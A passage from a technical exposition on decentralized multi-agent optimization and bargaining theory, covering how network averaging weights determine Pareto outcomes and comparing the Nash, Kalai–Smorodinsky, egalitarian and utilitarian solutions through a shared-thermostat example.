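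p_1 s_1 J_1(w) + … + p_N s_N J_N(w).

In the example, this is proportional to (2/3)w² + (1/3)(w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 1. The agents' costs are 1 and 4 at w = 1, compared with 2.25 each at w = 1.5. If the combination matrix is doubly stochastic, every entry of the Perron vector is 1/N, so equal step sizes give equal weights.

Chen and Sayed prove the result for consensus and both forms of diffusion, including with noisy gradients. They require smooth costs and a strongly convex weighted sum, but the individual costs need not be convex. The averaging weights can therefore determine whether the network settles. With costs w² and −½w², for example, the weighted sum has a unique minimum only if agent 1 has more than a third of the total weight.

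The agents' starting points affect the path their estimates take but not the solution they eventually reach. Suppose the two agents start at 10 and 40. If they only averaged, they would agree on 20, the average of their starting points with weights 2/3 and 1/3. If they also take gradient steps of size 0.01, their estimates are only about 0.3 apart after five rounds, but still about 17 away from the solution they eventually reach. Chen and Sayed show that, in general, the estimates first draw together at a speed that depends on the combination matrix, and then move almost as if a central computer were minimising the weighted sum.

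In a connected network, every agent that takes gradient steps has a positive weight, so the outcome is Pareto optimal up to the small errors described earlier. In the thermostat example, the positive weights rule out settling exactly on 18 or 25 degrees. An agent with a step size of zero has zero weight, because it passes on other agents' estimates without using its own cost.

### The effect of the wiring

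In one popular rule, each agent takes a plain average over its neighbourhood, which includes the agent itself. Yuan and colleagues show that agent k's entry in the Perron vector is then proportional to n_k, the number of agents in its neighbourhood.

The proof uses a condition called detailed balance, which is the "balanced weights" condition from the previous section:

p_k a_lk = p_l a_kl for every pair of agents k and l.

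If we add up both sides of the detailed balance equation over all k, the right-hand side becomes p_l, because agent l's weights add up to 1. The result is the equation that defines the Perron vector, so any list of positive numbers that adds up to 1 and satisfies detailed balance is the Perron vector. For plain averaging, n_k × 1/n_k = n_l × 1/n_l for any two neighbours, so p_k ∝ n_k satisfies detailed balance.

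Now suppose the three agents who share a thermostat communicate along a line. The agent in the middle has a neighbourhood of three and the others have neighbourhoods of two, so the weights are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. If all three agents use the same small step size, the temperature they reach depends on who is in the middle.

| Agent in the middle | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 (prefers 18) | 20.57 |
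| Agent 2 (prefers 20) | 20.86 |
| Agent 3 (prefers 25) | 21.57 |

The effect is larger when some agents have many more neighbours than others. If nine agents communicate only with a tenth, central agent, plain averaging gives the central agent 10/28 of the total weight, or about 36%. Yuan and colleagues also discuss a rule that weights each neighbour in proportion to the size of that neighbour's neighbourhood. Under that rule, the central agent's share rises to about 56%.

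Plain averaging has practical advantages, which may be why people use it despite the uneven influence. With plain averaging, an agent only needs to know how many neighbours it has. The Metropolis rule gives agents equal influence, but it requires neighbours to tell one another how many neighbours they have. Yuan and colleagues also find that plain averaging converges faster when neighbours have very different numbers of links.

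### Designing the averaging for a chosen outcome

Suppose the group has already chosen positive weights q_1, …, q_N, adding up to 1, for the agents' costs. Chen and Sayed show how to build a combination matrix with these weights as its Perron vector on any connected network with two-way links. With equal step sizes, agent k gives each neighbour l the weight

a_lk = (1/q_k) / max(n_k/q_k, n_l/q_l)

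and keeps the rest for itself. This is called Hastings' rule. Multiplying a_lk by q_k gives 1/max(n_k/q_k, n_l/q_l), which stays the same when we swap k and l, so detailed balance holds. When all the q_k are equal, the rule reduces to the Metropolis rule.

Suppose the three agents with the thermostat want weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which lead to 20.25 degrees. They communicate along a line, with agent 2 in the middle. The rule then gives the following averaging weights.

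| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gives | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 gives | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 gives | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Agent 2 treats all three estimates alike. Agent 1 gets its extra influence by holding on to more of its own estimate.

Different combination matrices can have the same Perron vector. In the two-agent example, where the Perron vector's entries are 2/3 and 1/3, Hastings' rule has agent 1 give agent 2 a weight of 0.25 and agent 2 give agent 1 a weight of 0.5. The original weights, 0.2 and 0.4, have the same ratio, and for two agents this ratio alone determines the Perron vector. The size of the weights still affects how quickly the agents agree.

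The group can also keep the same averaging and adjust the step sizes. Yuan and colleagues set agent k's step size proportional to q_k/p_k. In the example, agent 2 would take steps twice as large as agent 1's to return the solution to 1.5.

Agents who don't know the Perron vector can compute it together. Each agent k starts with a list that has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, and the agents repeatedly average their lists with the usual weights. In the example, agent 1's list goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) to (0.72, 0.28), and both agents' lists approach (2/3, 1/3).

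When all the costs have a common minimiser, the designer is free to favour the more accurate agents. Chen and Sayed show that if the costs also have the same curvature at that minimiser, and the agents' noise is independent, the error is smallest when each agent's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance. They simulated 30 agents with different noise levels and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. Every agent, including those with the noisiest data, was nearly as accurate as a central solver.

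When the agents' ideal points differ, the same weights have the side effect of favouring the agent with cleaner data. If agent 2's noise variance is four times agent 1's, the rule gives agent 1 a weight of 0.8 and agent 2 a weight of 0.2, and the outcome moves from 1.5 to 0.6, towards agent 1's ideal point. Cleaner data are not an obvious reason to give an agent more of what it wants.

### Groups that send information but receive none

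So far, every agent could influence every other, at least indirectly. *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks* (Ying and Sayed, 2014) studies networks where some groups send information to the rest but receive nothing back. Its examples include stubborn people, media organisations, celebrities with many followers, and intruders who feed a network false data. A broken link can also make communication one-way.

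Each sending group behaves like a separate network and settles on its own Pareto-optimal solution, with weights determined by its Perron vector and step sizes. Each receiving agent ends up near a fixed mixture of the sending groups' solutions. The mixture depends only on the averaging weights, so the receiving agents' costs have no effect on it in the limit of small steps.

Suppose agents 1 and 3 in the thermostat example ignore the others and stay at 18 and 25 degrees. Agent 2 gives a weight of 0.5 to its own estimate, 0.3 to agent 1's and 0.2 to agent 3's. Without gradient steps, its estimate w would settle where w = 0.5w + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 25, which gives 20.8 degrees. With a step size of 0.01, its preference for 20 degrees lowers this only to about 20.78. The effect is small because the step size scales down the pull of agent 2's own cost, but not the fraction of the distance it moves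 toward the other agents' estimates in each round.

An agent can lose its influence this way even if no sender is directly connected to it. Ying and Sayed describe an eight-agent network in which agents 1 to 3 form one sending group, agents 4 and 5 form another, and agents 6 to 8 receive. Agent 7 receives information only from agents 6 and 8. From the averaging weights in their example, we calculate that its final estimate is about 65% the first group's solution and 35% the second's. For agent 8, which receives information directly from the first group, the shares are 78% and 22%.

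If there is only one sending group, the whole network adopts its solution. If that group is a single agent, that agent alone determines the solution. If several sending groups disagree, the network never reaches agreement, no matter how small the steps are.

A receiving agent's mixture need not be Pareto optimal either. Suppose the two agents in the earlier two-dial example listen to nobody, and a third agent gives them equal weight. The third agent settles on the halfway compromise (0.5, 0.5), although the first two would both prefer (0.8, 0.2). If (0.8, 0.2) is also the third agent's ideal point, all three would be better off there.

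Ying and Sayed point out, though, that one-way links can limit the damage from outlying data, since agents that only receive cannot pass their errors back.

### Agents who start with different priorities

The methods above assume that the weights are already settled. Blondin and Hale (2020), in *An Algorithm for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Optimization*, let the agents disagree about them at first. Agent i starts with positive priorities r_i1, …, r_iN that add up to 1, one for each agent's cost, including the costs of agents it never communicates with.

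In each round, agent i first moves its priority list r_i towards its neighbours' lists by adding c times the sum of the differences r_j − r_i, where c is a positive number less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. It then averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates, giving neighbour j's estimate the weight r_ij and its own the weight r_ii plus its priorities for all the agents who are not its neighbours. Finally, it takes a gradient step on its own cost. In one version, from *A Decentralized Multi-Objective Optimization Algorithm* (Blondin and Hale, 2020), the agent also moves its estimate back into the feasible set if the step has left it.

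The links are two-way, so when one agent's list moves towards a neighbour's, the neighbour's list moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sum of the lists therefore never changes. The lists all converge to their average, r̄, in which each counts equally, however many neighbours its agent has.

Detailed balance shows why r̄ also gives the weights on the costs. Once the lists agree, agent i gives its neighbour j the weight r̄_j, and agent j gives agent i the weight r̄_i. Then

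r̄_i × r̄_j = r̄_j × r̄_i,

so r̄ satisfies detailed balance and is the Perron vector. With equal step sizes, the network therefore minimises r̄_1 J_1 + … + r̄_N J_N. The argument needs two-way links, because with a one-way link one side of the equation would be zero. Blondin and Hale reach the same limit by multiplying out the combination matrices.

The convergence proof in their longer paper has a gap because it sums the agents' squared errors with equal weights, which works for doubly stochastic averaging but not in general. Weighting each agent's error by its averaged priority should fix this step.

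The simulations match the theory. In the first paper, two agents with the costs 2(x − 15)² + 100 and 5(x + 275)² + 10,000 ran the algorithm from 20 pairs of priority lists, for 100,000 rounds each. In one run, agent 1 gave its own cost a priority of 0.577, and agent 2 gave agent 1's cost a priority of 0.026. The best decision for the average priority, about 0.30, is −232.34, and the algorithm reached −232.33. Across the 20 runs, the decisions ranged from about −266 to −12, covering much of the Pareto front, and each was within 0.1 of the exact answer.

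The longer paper repeats the two-agent test with ten decision variables and adds two larger tests. In a run with three agents, the starting priorities were:

| | Cost of agent 1 | Cost of agent 2 | Cost of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's priorities | 0.350 | 0.303 | 0.348 |
| Agent 2's priorities | 0.223 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| Agent 3's priorities | 0.632 | 0.249 | 0.119 |
| Average | 0.401 | 0.312 | 0.287 |

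All ten numbers in the final decision were within about 0.01 of the optimum for the averaged priorities. With 100 agents and 100 decision variables, the weighted cost reached −49.64, compared with an optimum of −50.11. Progress was slow at first because large gradients kept pushing the estimates against the limits of the feasible set, −1,000 and 1,000. All these tests used quadratic costs, so they provide little evidence of how the algorithm performs with other costs.

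### Why small priorities slow convergence

Blondin and Hale warn against very small starting priorities. Priorities also serve as averaging weights, so if an agent's cost has a low priority, its neighbours give little weight to its estimates. This matters most when other agents depend on it to pass on information. Suppose three agents communicate along a line and agree to give the middle agent a priority of 0.01. Each outer agent then keeps 99% of its own estimate in every round, so averaging takes about 69 rounds to halve the gap between the outer agents. If the middle agent's priority is 1/3, halving the gap takes fewer than two rounds.

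Their general bound is much more pessimistic. If m is the number of agents and η is the smallest starting priority, it guarantees only that the disagreement left from the start shrinks by a factor of

(1 − η^(m−1))^(1/(m−1))

per round. The power m − 1 allows for information that must cross up to m − 1 links, each with a weight as low as η. For three agents and η = 0.01, this means about 14,000 rounds to halve the disagreement. With 100 agents, η is at most 0.01 and the bound is useless, since η^99 is at most 10^−198, yet the simulation with 100 agents came close to the optimum. The bound also ignores the shape of the network. If all the agents are neighbours and their priorities already agree, they all compute the same average, so one round of averaging removes the disagreement however small the priorities are.

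### Should wiring decide?

An obvious objection to letting the network determine the weights is that it's unfair. In the ten-agent example, the central agent gets 36% of the total weight because of where its links go, although its needs are no greater than anyone else's and nobody has agreed to the arrangement. Pareto optimality doesn't rule this out, just as it doesn't rule out letting one agent dictate the decision.

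An agent can also gain influence by giving less weight to the others. In the two-agent example, if agent 2 cuts the weight it gives to agent 1 from 0.4 to 0.1, the Perron vector changes from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 2/3). The outcome then moves from 1 to 2, closer to agent 2's ideal point of 3. Agent 2 does not need to exaggerate its cost, a tactic that a later section covers. If both agents give each other no weight, they never agree.

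The usual reply to concerns about unequal influence is that a group can choose the weights first and then design the averaging to fit. Hastings' rule does this on any connected network with two-way links, and Chen and Sayed conclude that networks with different wiring can be made to perform almost identically when the steps are small. The group can also use doubly stochastic averaging and multiply each agent's cost by its weight, as in Chen and Sayed's 2012 paper. I find this convincing as far as the mathematics goes, because unequal influence results from particular averaging rules rather than from networks as such.

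*Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares these two designs for gradient tracking. Both target the same weighted sum of costs, but building the weights into the averaging can be faster than multiplying the costs by them. Multiplying the costs by unequal weights adds a penalty to the bound on the agents' disagreement. This penalty grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, so a ratio of 4 to 1 contributes a factor of 2. Liu and colleagues recommend giving each agent a number of links roughly proportional to its weight, so the chosen weights determine the wiring.

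The reply assumes that the agents follow the rule and that the designer controls the averaging. In a wireless network, the averaging weights may depend on how well signals travel between agents. *A Joint Power-Privacy Control Framework for Decentralized Learning* (2026) deals with such a case by dividing each agent's gradient by its Perron entry, which restores equal weights on the agents' costs. But the agents need to know their Perron entries before they average, and *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty when one-way links change over time. For agents that only receive, the correction is impossible even in a fixed network, because their Perron entries are zero.

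## Bargaining solutions: choosing one point from the Pareto front

Even if the averaging is designed to fit chosen weights, somebody must still choose them. Bargaining theory starts instead from d_k, the cost to agent k if the group fails to agree. The list (d_1, …, d_N) is the disagreement point, and d_k − J_k(w) is agent k's gain from agreeing on w. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes the set of feasible costs and the disagreement point and selects an outcome.

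An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any single agent can cause disagreement, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Agent k should therefore not accept a cost above d_k. A decision is individually rational if it keeps every agent's cost within this limit.

Individual rationality can exclude much of the Pareto set. Suppose each agent in the thermostat example has a cost of 25 without an agreement, the same as at a setting five degrees from its ideal point. Agent 1 then rejects anything above 23 degrees and agent 3 rejects anything below 20, so only the settings from 20 to 23 remain. If each agent's cost without an agreement is only 9, agent 1 rejects anything above 21 degrees and agent 3 rejects anything below 22, so no agreement is possible.

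From here on, disagreement costs each agent 49 unless stated otherwise. Every setting from 18 to 25 is then individually rational, though agent 3 gains nothing at 18 and agent 1 gains nothing at 25.

### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational agents should expect from such a situation. He assumed that they judge lotteries by their expected costs and can agree on a lottery, which makes the set of possible gains convex. He also assumed that this set is closed and bounded, and that some agreement benefits both agents. In the terms used here, he required four things of a solution:

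- Pareto optimality: the agents do not settle on a dominated outcome.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the outcome does not depend on the unit or the zero point of either agent's cost, provided the disagreement cost changes with it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but the selected outcome and the disagreement point remain, the selected outcome stays the same.

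Nash defended the last condition by imagining two people who think an outcome is fair when many options are available. They should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other options, which leaves them with the smaller set.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the individually rational outcome with the largest product of gains, (d_1 − J_1)(d_2 − J_2).

To prove this, we plot each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are the two gains, and choose units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No possible outcome has gains totaling more than 2. If one did, every point on the line segment from (1, 1) to it would also be possible, because the set of possible outcomes is convex. At (1, 1) the product of the gains changes at the same rate as their sum, so points on the segment close to (1, 1) would have products above 1, which contradicts the choice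 of (1, 1).

All the possible outcomes therefore lie on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. Nash enclosed them in a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side on this line. If every point in the square were available, Pareto optimality and symmetry would make (1, 1) the only solution. Independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps (1, 1) as the solution when we remove the points that were not originally available, because (1, 1) was available. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units.

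The argument also works for N agents, using the product of all N gains. In the thermostat example, this product is largest at about 21.2 degrees, where the costs are about 10.4, 1.5 and 14.3. Lotteries would not help these agents. Because their costs are convex, setting the thermostat to a lottery's average temperature is at least as good for each agent as the lottery itself.

One of Nash's examples shows how maximizing the product of the agents' gains differs from maximizing their sum. Bill and Jack barter nine objects, each with a stated value to Bill and another to Jack. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, with a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, their total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, with a product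 of only 56. Under Nash's rule, a change is an improvement when one agent's gain rises by a larger factor than the other's falls. That comparison makes sense even if the two agents measure value in unrelated units, as Bill and Jack do.

### The weights at the Nash solution

Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms,

ln(d_1 − J_1(w)) + … + ln(d_N − J_N(w)).

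If the costs are smooth and the solution is not on the boundary of the feasible set, the gradient of this sum is zero there, which means that

∇J_1(w)/(d_1 − J_1(w)) + … + ∇J_N(w)/(d_N − J_N(w)) = 0.

This is the condition for Pareto stationarity, with weights proportional to 1/(d_k − J_k(w)). For convex costs, the Nash solution therefore minimises the weighted sum of costs with those weights. In the thermostat example, the gains d_k − J_k(w) are about 38.6, 47.5 and 34.7, so the weights are about 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. Agent 3 has the largest weight because it gains the least.

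These weights can't be set beforehand because they depend on the solution. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) express the search for the solution as a form of gradient descent that divides each agent's gradient by that agent's current gain, so the weights change at every step.

Dividing each agent's gradient by its gain also solves the units problem. If agent 3 multiplies both its cost and its disagreement cost by 4, its gradient and its gain both grow fourfold, so the solution stays at 21.2 degrees. With fixed equal weights, the same change moved the decision from 21 to 23 degrees.

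At the Nash solution, each agent's gain multiplied by its weight, 1/(d_k − J_k), is 1. So if we scale the agents' gains by these weights, the Nash solution gives everyone the same gain and maximizes the total. This is why the point (1, 1) was convenient in the proof.

Maximizing the product can also give a unique solution where a weighted sum leaves a tie. In the earlier example of two agents who split a bill of 10 euros, no weights single out the even split. If disagreement would cost each agent 10 euros, an agent who pays x gains 10 − x and the other gains x. The product is largest when each pays 5 euros.

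Dropping the symmetry condition allows other rules, such as the weighted Nash rules that Kıbrıs describes. These raise each agent's gain to a power p_k, interpreted as that agent's bargaining power, and then multiply the results. The weight on agent k's cost is then proportional to p_k/(d_k − J_k). Giving agent 3 twice the power of each of the others moves the thermostat to about 21.9 degrees. A group that uses such a rule has to justify the powers, much as it would have to justify weights.

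### Proportional gains

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's four conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and obtained a different solution.

Under Nash's rule, adding an option can leave one agent worse off, even when neither agent's best possible outcome changes. For example, two friends are choosing a café, and for each of them, failing to agree is as bad as a ten-minute walk. One café is next to the first friend and ten minutes from the second, another is the reverse, and a third is three minutes from both. The gains over not agreeing are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), so the rule selects the third café, which has the largest product of gains, 49. Then a new café opens next to the first friend and four minutes from the second, with gains of (10, 6). Its product is 60, so the rule selects it, and the second friend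 now walks four minutes instead of three.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative condition, individual monotonicity, rules this out. It states that additional options must not make an agent worse off if they leave the best that the other agent could hope for unchanged. Let b_k be agent k's lowest cost at any individually rational outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both agents obtain the same fraction of their largest possible gain,

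(d_k − J_k)/(d_k − b_k).

For the friends, this means a lottery that picks the new café with probability 5/7 and the café next to the second friend with probability 2/7. Each friend's expected walk is then about 2.9 minutes, slightly less than before the new café opened.

To prove that no other rule meets the new conditions, we choose units so that each agent's largest possible gain is 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome then gives both agents the same gain, c. Now we consider a smaller problem in which the only possible gains are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (c, c) and their mixtures. This problem is symmetric, so its solution must be (c, c). Adding back the other outcomes does not change either agent's largest possible gain, so by individual monotonicity neither agent can end up with less than c. Since (c, c) is Pareto optimal, neither can get more than c without the other getting less, so the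 solution is still (c, c).

With three or more agents, equal fractions may be impossible. In the thermostat example, each agent's largest possible gain is 49, so equal fractions would require a temperature equally far from 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and no such temperature exists. Kıbrıs defines the solution for any number of agents by making the smallest fraction as large as possible. This gives 21.5 degrees, where agents 1 and 3 obtain 75% of their largest possible gains and agent 2 obtains about 95%.

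Kıbrıs's model also assumes that agents can throw away part of their gains. Agent 2 could then equalise the fractions by making itself as uncomfortable as the other two, but this helps nobody and the result is only weakly Pareto optimal. In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) characterises an extension that avoids this waste. It first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, so agent 2 keeps its 95%.

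The usual objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it depends on outcomes nobody expects to reach. Suppose the group has used it to choose 21.5 degrees, and then a fault prevents the thermostat from going any higher. The group can still have 21.5, but agent 3's largest possible gain has fallen from 49 to 36.75, so 21.5 degrees now gives agent 3 100% of its largest possible gain and agent 1 only 75% of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore drops to about 20.8 degrees, while the Nash solution stays at 21.2.

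A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can reply that the fault does weaken agent 3's claim, since agent 3 would otherwise get nearly everything still available to it while agent 1 makes almost all the concessions. I think this reply has some force if the lost settings were serious proposals, but little if nobody had considered them. Even when individual monotonicity replaces Nash's condition, an agent can still lose from additional options if they improve the best outcome another agent could get.

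### Equal gains and lowest total cost

Guaranteeing that additional options never hurt anyone requires comparing the agents' costs directly. The egalitarian solution, which Kıbrıs credits to a 1977 paper by Kalai, makes the smallest gain d_k − J_k as large as possible. When all the gains are equal, adding options can only raise the common level, so no agent loses. Kalai showed that the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies this guarantee, a strong form of monotonicity, together with symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and independence of each cost's zero point. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extend the result to situations in which subgroups can also cooperate, showing that only egalitarian solutions are monotonic given other weak axioms.

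The rule is not scale invariant, and neither is the utilitarian solution, which minimises the total cost, as an earlier section showed. The utilitarian solution satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is not monotonic. In the café example it also selects the new café, because the total walking time falls from six minutes to four.

The table shows the temperature that each rule selects before and after agent 3 multiplies its cost and its disagreement cost by 4.

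| Rule | Original costs | Agent 3's costs times 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Egalitarian | 21.5 | 19 |
| Utilitarian | 21 | 23 |

The change of unit makes the utilitarian solution warmer and the egalitarian solution cooler. A degree of cold now counts four times as much for agent 3, so the total cost is lowest in a warmer room. But avoiding disagreement is also worth four times as much to agent 3, so the others can concede less and it will still gain as much as they do. At 19 degrees, the gains are 48, 48 and 52.

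Critics object that neither result means anything unless the agents share a unit of cost. Those who favour these rules can answer that sometimes the agents do share one, and that a rule which ignores it loses relevant information. If agent 3 actually suffers four times as much from both the cold and disagreement, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same. But the table also shows that comparable costs do not settle whether the room should then be warmer or colder. An egalitarian group would give the agent who suffers most from the cold a colder room, which many people would find perverse.

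Another objection to the utilitarian solution is that it ignores the disagreement point. If agent 3 could have a cost of 9 without the others, it would have no reason to accept 21 degrees, where its cost is 16. Kıbrıs notes that the usual remedy is to minimise the total cost over individually rational decisions only, which here would give 22 degrees.

Scale invariance covers changes in the unit and zero point of an agent's cost function, but not nonlinear changes that alter the agent's attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1 on the candidate's imports from the Union. The Union's gain is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a gain of √t, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff to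 about 0.38. The candidate still prefers higher tariffs, but it gets a worse deal. Kıbrıs cites a general result that, under both rules, an agent benefits when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

The next section describes a rule that does not use the values of the agents' costs at all.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

The choice of disagreement point can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose agent 3 buys a heater that would reduce its disagreement cost from 49 to 25. Its preferences between temperatures do not change, but the Nash solution rises from 21.2 to 22.1 degrees, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from 21.5 to 22.2, and the egalitarian solution from 21.5 to 23.2. Only the utilitarian solution stays the same. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, requires a solution to respond in this way, giving a better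 outcome to an agent whose fallback improves while the others' fallbacks stay the same.

In some negotiations, the status quo is the natural fallback. If talks between the European Union and a candidate country fail, the country keeps its existing tariff and stays outside the Union. For organisations that could pool their resources, the fallback is often what each could achieve alone.

When agents affect one another even without an agreement, the fallback may be a Nash equilibrium, which is different from the Nash bargaining solution. Blocq and Orda (2016), in *How Good is Bargained Routing?*, study users who send traffic over the same set of parallel links. Without an agreement, each user divides its traffic among the links to minimise its own cost, such as total delay, given what the others do. Under their assumptions, this leads to a unique equilibrium, which can be very inefficient.

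If all users care about the same kind of cost, such as delay, Blocq and Orda prove that bargaining makes every user strictly better off than at the equilibrium. If there are only two users, or if all users have equal amounts of traffic, the Nash bargaining solution also minimises the total cost. With more than two users and unequal traffic, it may not, and they give an example in which bargaining removes only part of the inefficiency. If users care about different kinds of cost, there may be no agreement that benefits them all.

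Another possible fallback is a deal with somebody else. In *Distributed bargaining in dyadic-exchange networks* (Richert and Cortés, 2014), each agent can form a pair with one neighbour, and the two divide a fixed benefit. A division is balanced if both agents gain the same amount over the best offer each could get from another neighbour. For example, suppose a pair can divide 10 units, and one agent could get 4 elsewhere while the other could get nothing. The agreement is worth 6 units more than their alternatives combined, so each agent gains 3 in a balanced division, and they receive 7 and 3.

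In a network, those alternatives depend on what the other pairs have agreed, so the disagreement points and the agreements must be found together. Richert and Cortés design an algorithm in which agents predict whom to pair with and adjust their shares, using information from agents at most two links away. They prove that it converges to a balanced outcome in which no agent would gain by switching partners. In a simulation of wireless devices that share transmission time, cooperation raised the network's total capacity by around 16%.

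Agents may also try to influence the disagreement point. In Nash's 1950 model, neither agent could affect the other without the other's consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to agents who can make threats. If the others could credibly threaten to raise agent 3's disagreement cost from 49 to 100, the Nash solution would fall from 21.2 degrees to about 20.3, and they would benefit even without carrying out the threat. None of these rules corrects for an unfair disagreement point, so a group that wants a fair outcome has reason to ask how that point came about.

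### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the steps of a negotiation, whereas Nash's conditions describe only its result. Two agents want to divide one unit of a good. The first proposes a division, and the second either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-proposal in the next round. They take turns proposing until one of them accepts. A share received one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is slightly below 1.

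Suppose that whoever makes a proposal can expect to keep a share x. An agent who rejects an offer can then obtain x in the next round, which is worth δx now. The proposer should therefore offer exactly δx and keep the rest, so x = 1 − δx, or

x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 the first proposer keeps about 52.6% of the good, and with δ = 0.99 about 50.3%. As δ approaches 1 and delay matters less, the division approaches one half each, which is the Nash solution when disagreement gives both agents nothing. Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which neither agent relies on threats it would not carry out, and that in this equilibrium the agents agree on the first proposal.

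Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the connection holds more generally. They study agents who want to settle quickly, either because they are impatient or because negotiations might break down. As either motive becomes negligible, the outcome approaches a Nash solution, but the appropriate disagreement point depends on the motive. It is what the agents get while the negotiation continues if they are impatient, and what they would get after a breakdown if they fear one.

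Unequal patience has the same effect as unequal bargaining power. If one agent loses 1% of the value of its share with each round of delay and the other loses 2%, the more patient agent gets about two thirds of the good.

The model supports the Nash solution only to the extent that real negotiations resemble the model. Serrano's *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (2020) surveys many other procedures, some of which lead to other solutions. In one by Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, agents reach the Nash solution if they cannot revise their claims and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. Groups that learn by trial and error may settle on the Nash or the egalitarian solution, depending on how they make mistakes.

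### Computing the Nash solution in a network

The sum of logarithms is useful for networks because each term involves only one agent. Agent k can take −ln(d_k − J_k(w)) as its new cost function and run any of the methods described earlier for minimising a total cost. Its gradient is

∇J_k(w)/(d_k − J_k(w)),

which it can calculate from its own cost and its own disagreement cost. If J_k is convex, the new cost is convex too. The agents never have to agree on weights or convert their costs to a common unit.

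If the agents average their estimates with a combination matrix that is not doubly stochastic, the network approaches a weighted Nash solution in which each agent's bargaining power is proportional to its entry in the matrix's Perron vector times its step size. For example, if the three agents with the thermostat communicate along a line with agent 2 in the middle, plain averaging with equal small step sizes leads to about 21.1 degrees instead of 21.2.

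The logarithm is defined only where the agent has a positive gain, so agent 3 cannot calculate its gradient at 17 degrees, where its cost is 64. When the costs are convex, the decisions that benefit everyone form a convex set, so if all the agents start in this set, averaging keeps their estimates in it. But an agent's gradient becomes very large as its gain approaches zero, and an ordinary step from such a point may overshoot. The convergence proof for diffusion also assumed an upper limit on the curvature of each cost, which does not exist here, so the agents need to start well away from the edge of the set and take small steps.

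*Resource Sharing in the Edge* (Zafari, Basu and colleagues, 2020) applies the sum of logarithms to companies that run small data centres close to their users. Some companies have more requests than they can handle, while others have spare capacity. Together they decide how much computing, storage and communication capacity each will provide to every application, including those of other companies' customers. Each company's disagreement point is the best it could do with its own customers and equipment.

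Their algorithm assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, such as the capacity of a data centre. All the companies first announce their customers' requests. One company then calculates its best allocation using the current multipliers, updates them, and passes the results to the next. The companies repeat this cycle until the allocation meets the conditions for an optimum. Zafari and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the Nash solution for a class of concave benefit functions, assuming that the optimal solution uses all the available capacity. The algorithm needs no central computer, but one broken link between companies can interrupt it, which is the weakness that Chen and Sayed saw in loops.

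Zafari and colleagues simulated groups of three and six companies, in one case using requests from real data centre records. The agreement left every company better off than working alone. The average share of each request that the companies could satisfy rose by about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the setting. With 20 applications for each of three companies, it rose from 91% to 99%. However, some customers received fewer resources, because companies with spare capacity profited from diverting some from their own customers to those of the company that was short of capacity.

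They also report a score above 0.95 on Jain's index, a measure of equality that reaches 1 when everyone has the same amount. These results show that sharing can be worthwhile, but they are weak evidence for the Nash solution in particular, because the study compared it only with not sharing. Some simulated companies had ample spare capacity, so almost any sensible way of sharing would have helped. Comparing the Nash solution with the lowest total cost or with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have shown how much the choice of rule matters.

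## Reaching agreement from gradients or preferred directions alone

To find the Nash solution, a group must know each agent's costs as numbers, including the cost of having no agreement. Many people could say whether they would like a room warmer or cooler, but couldn't put a number on what a temperature of 23 degrees costs them. Some methods for reaching agreement need only local information, either each agent's gradient or just the direction in which the agent would most like to move.

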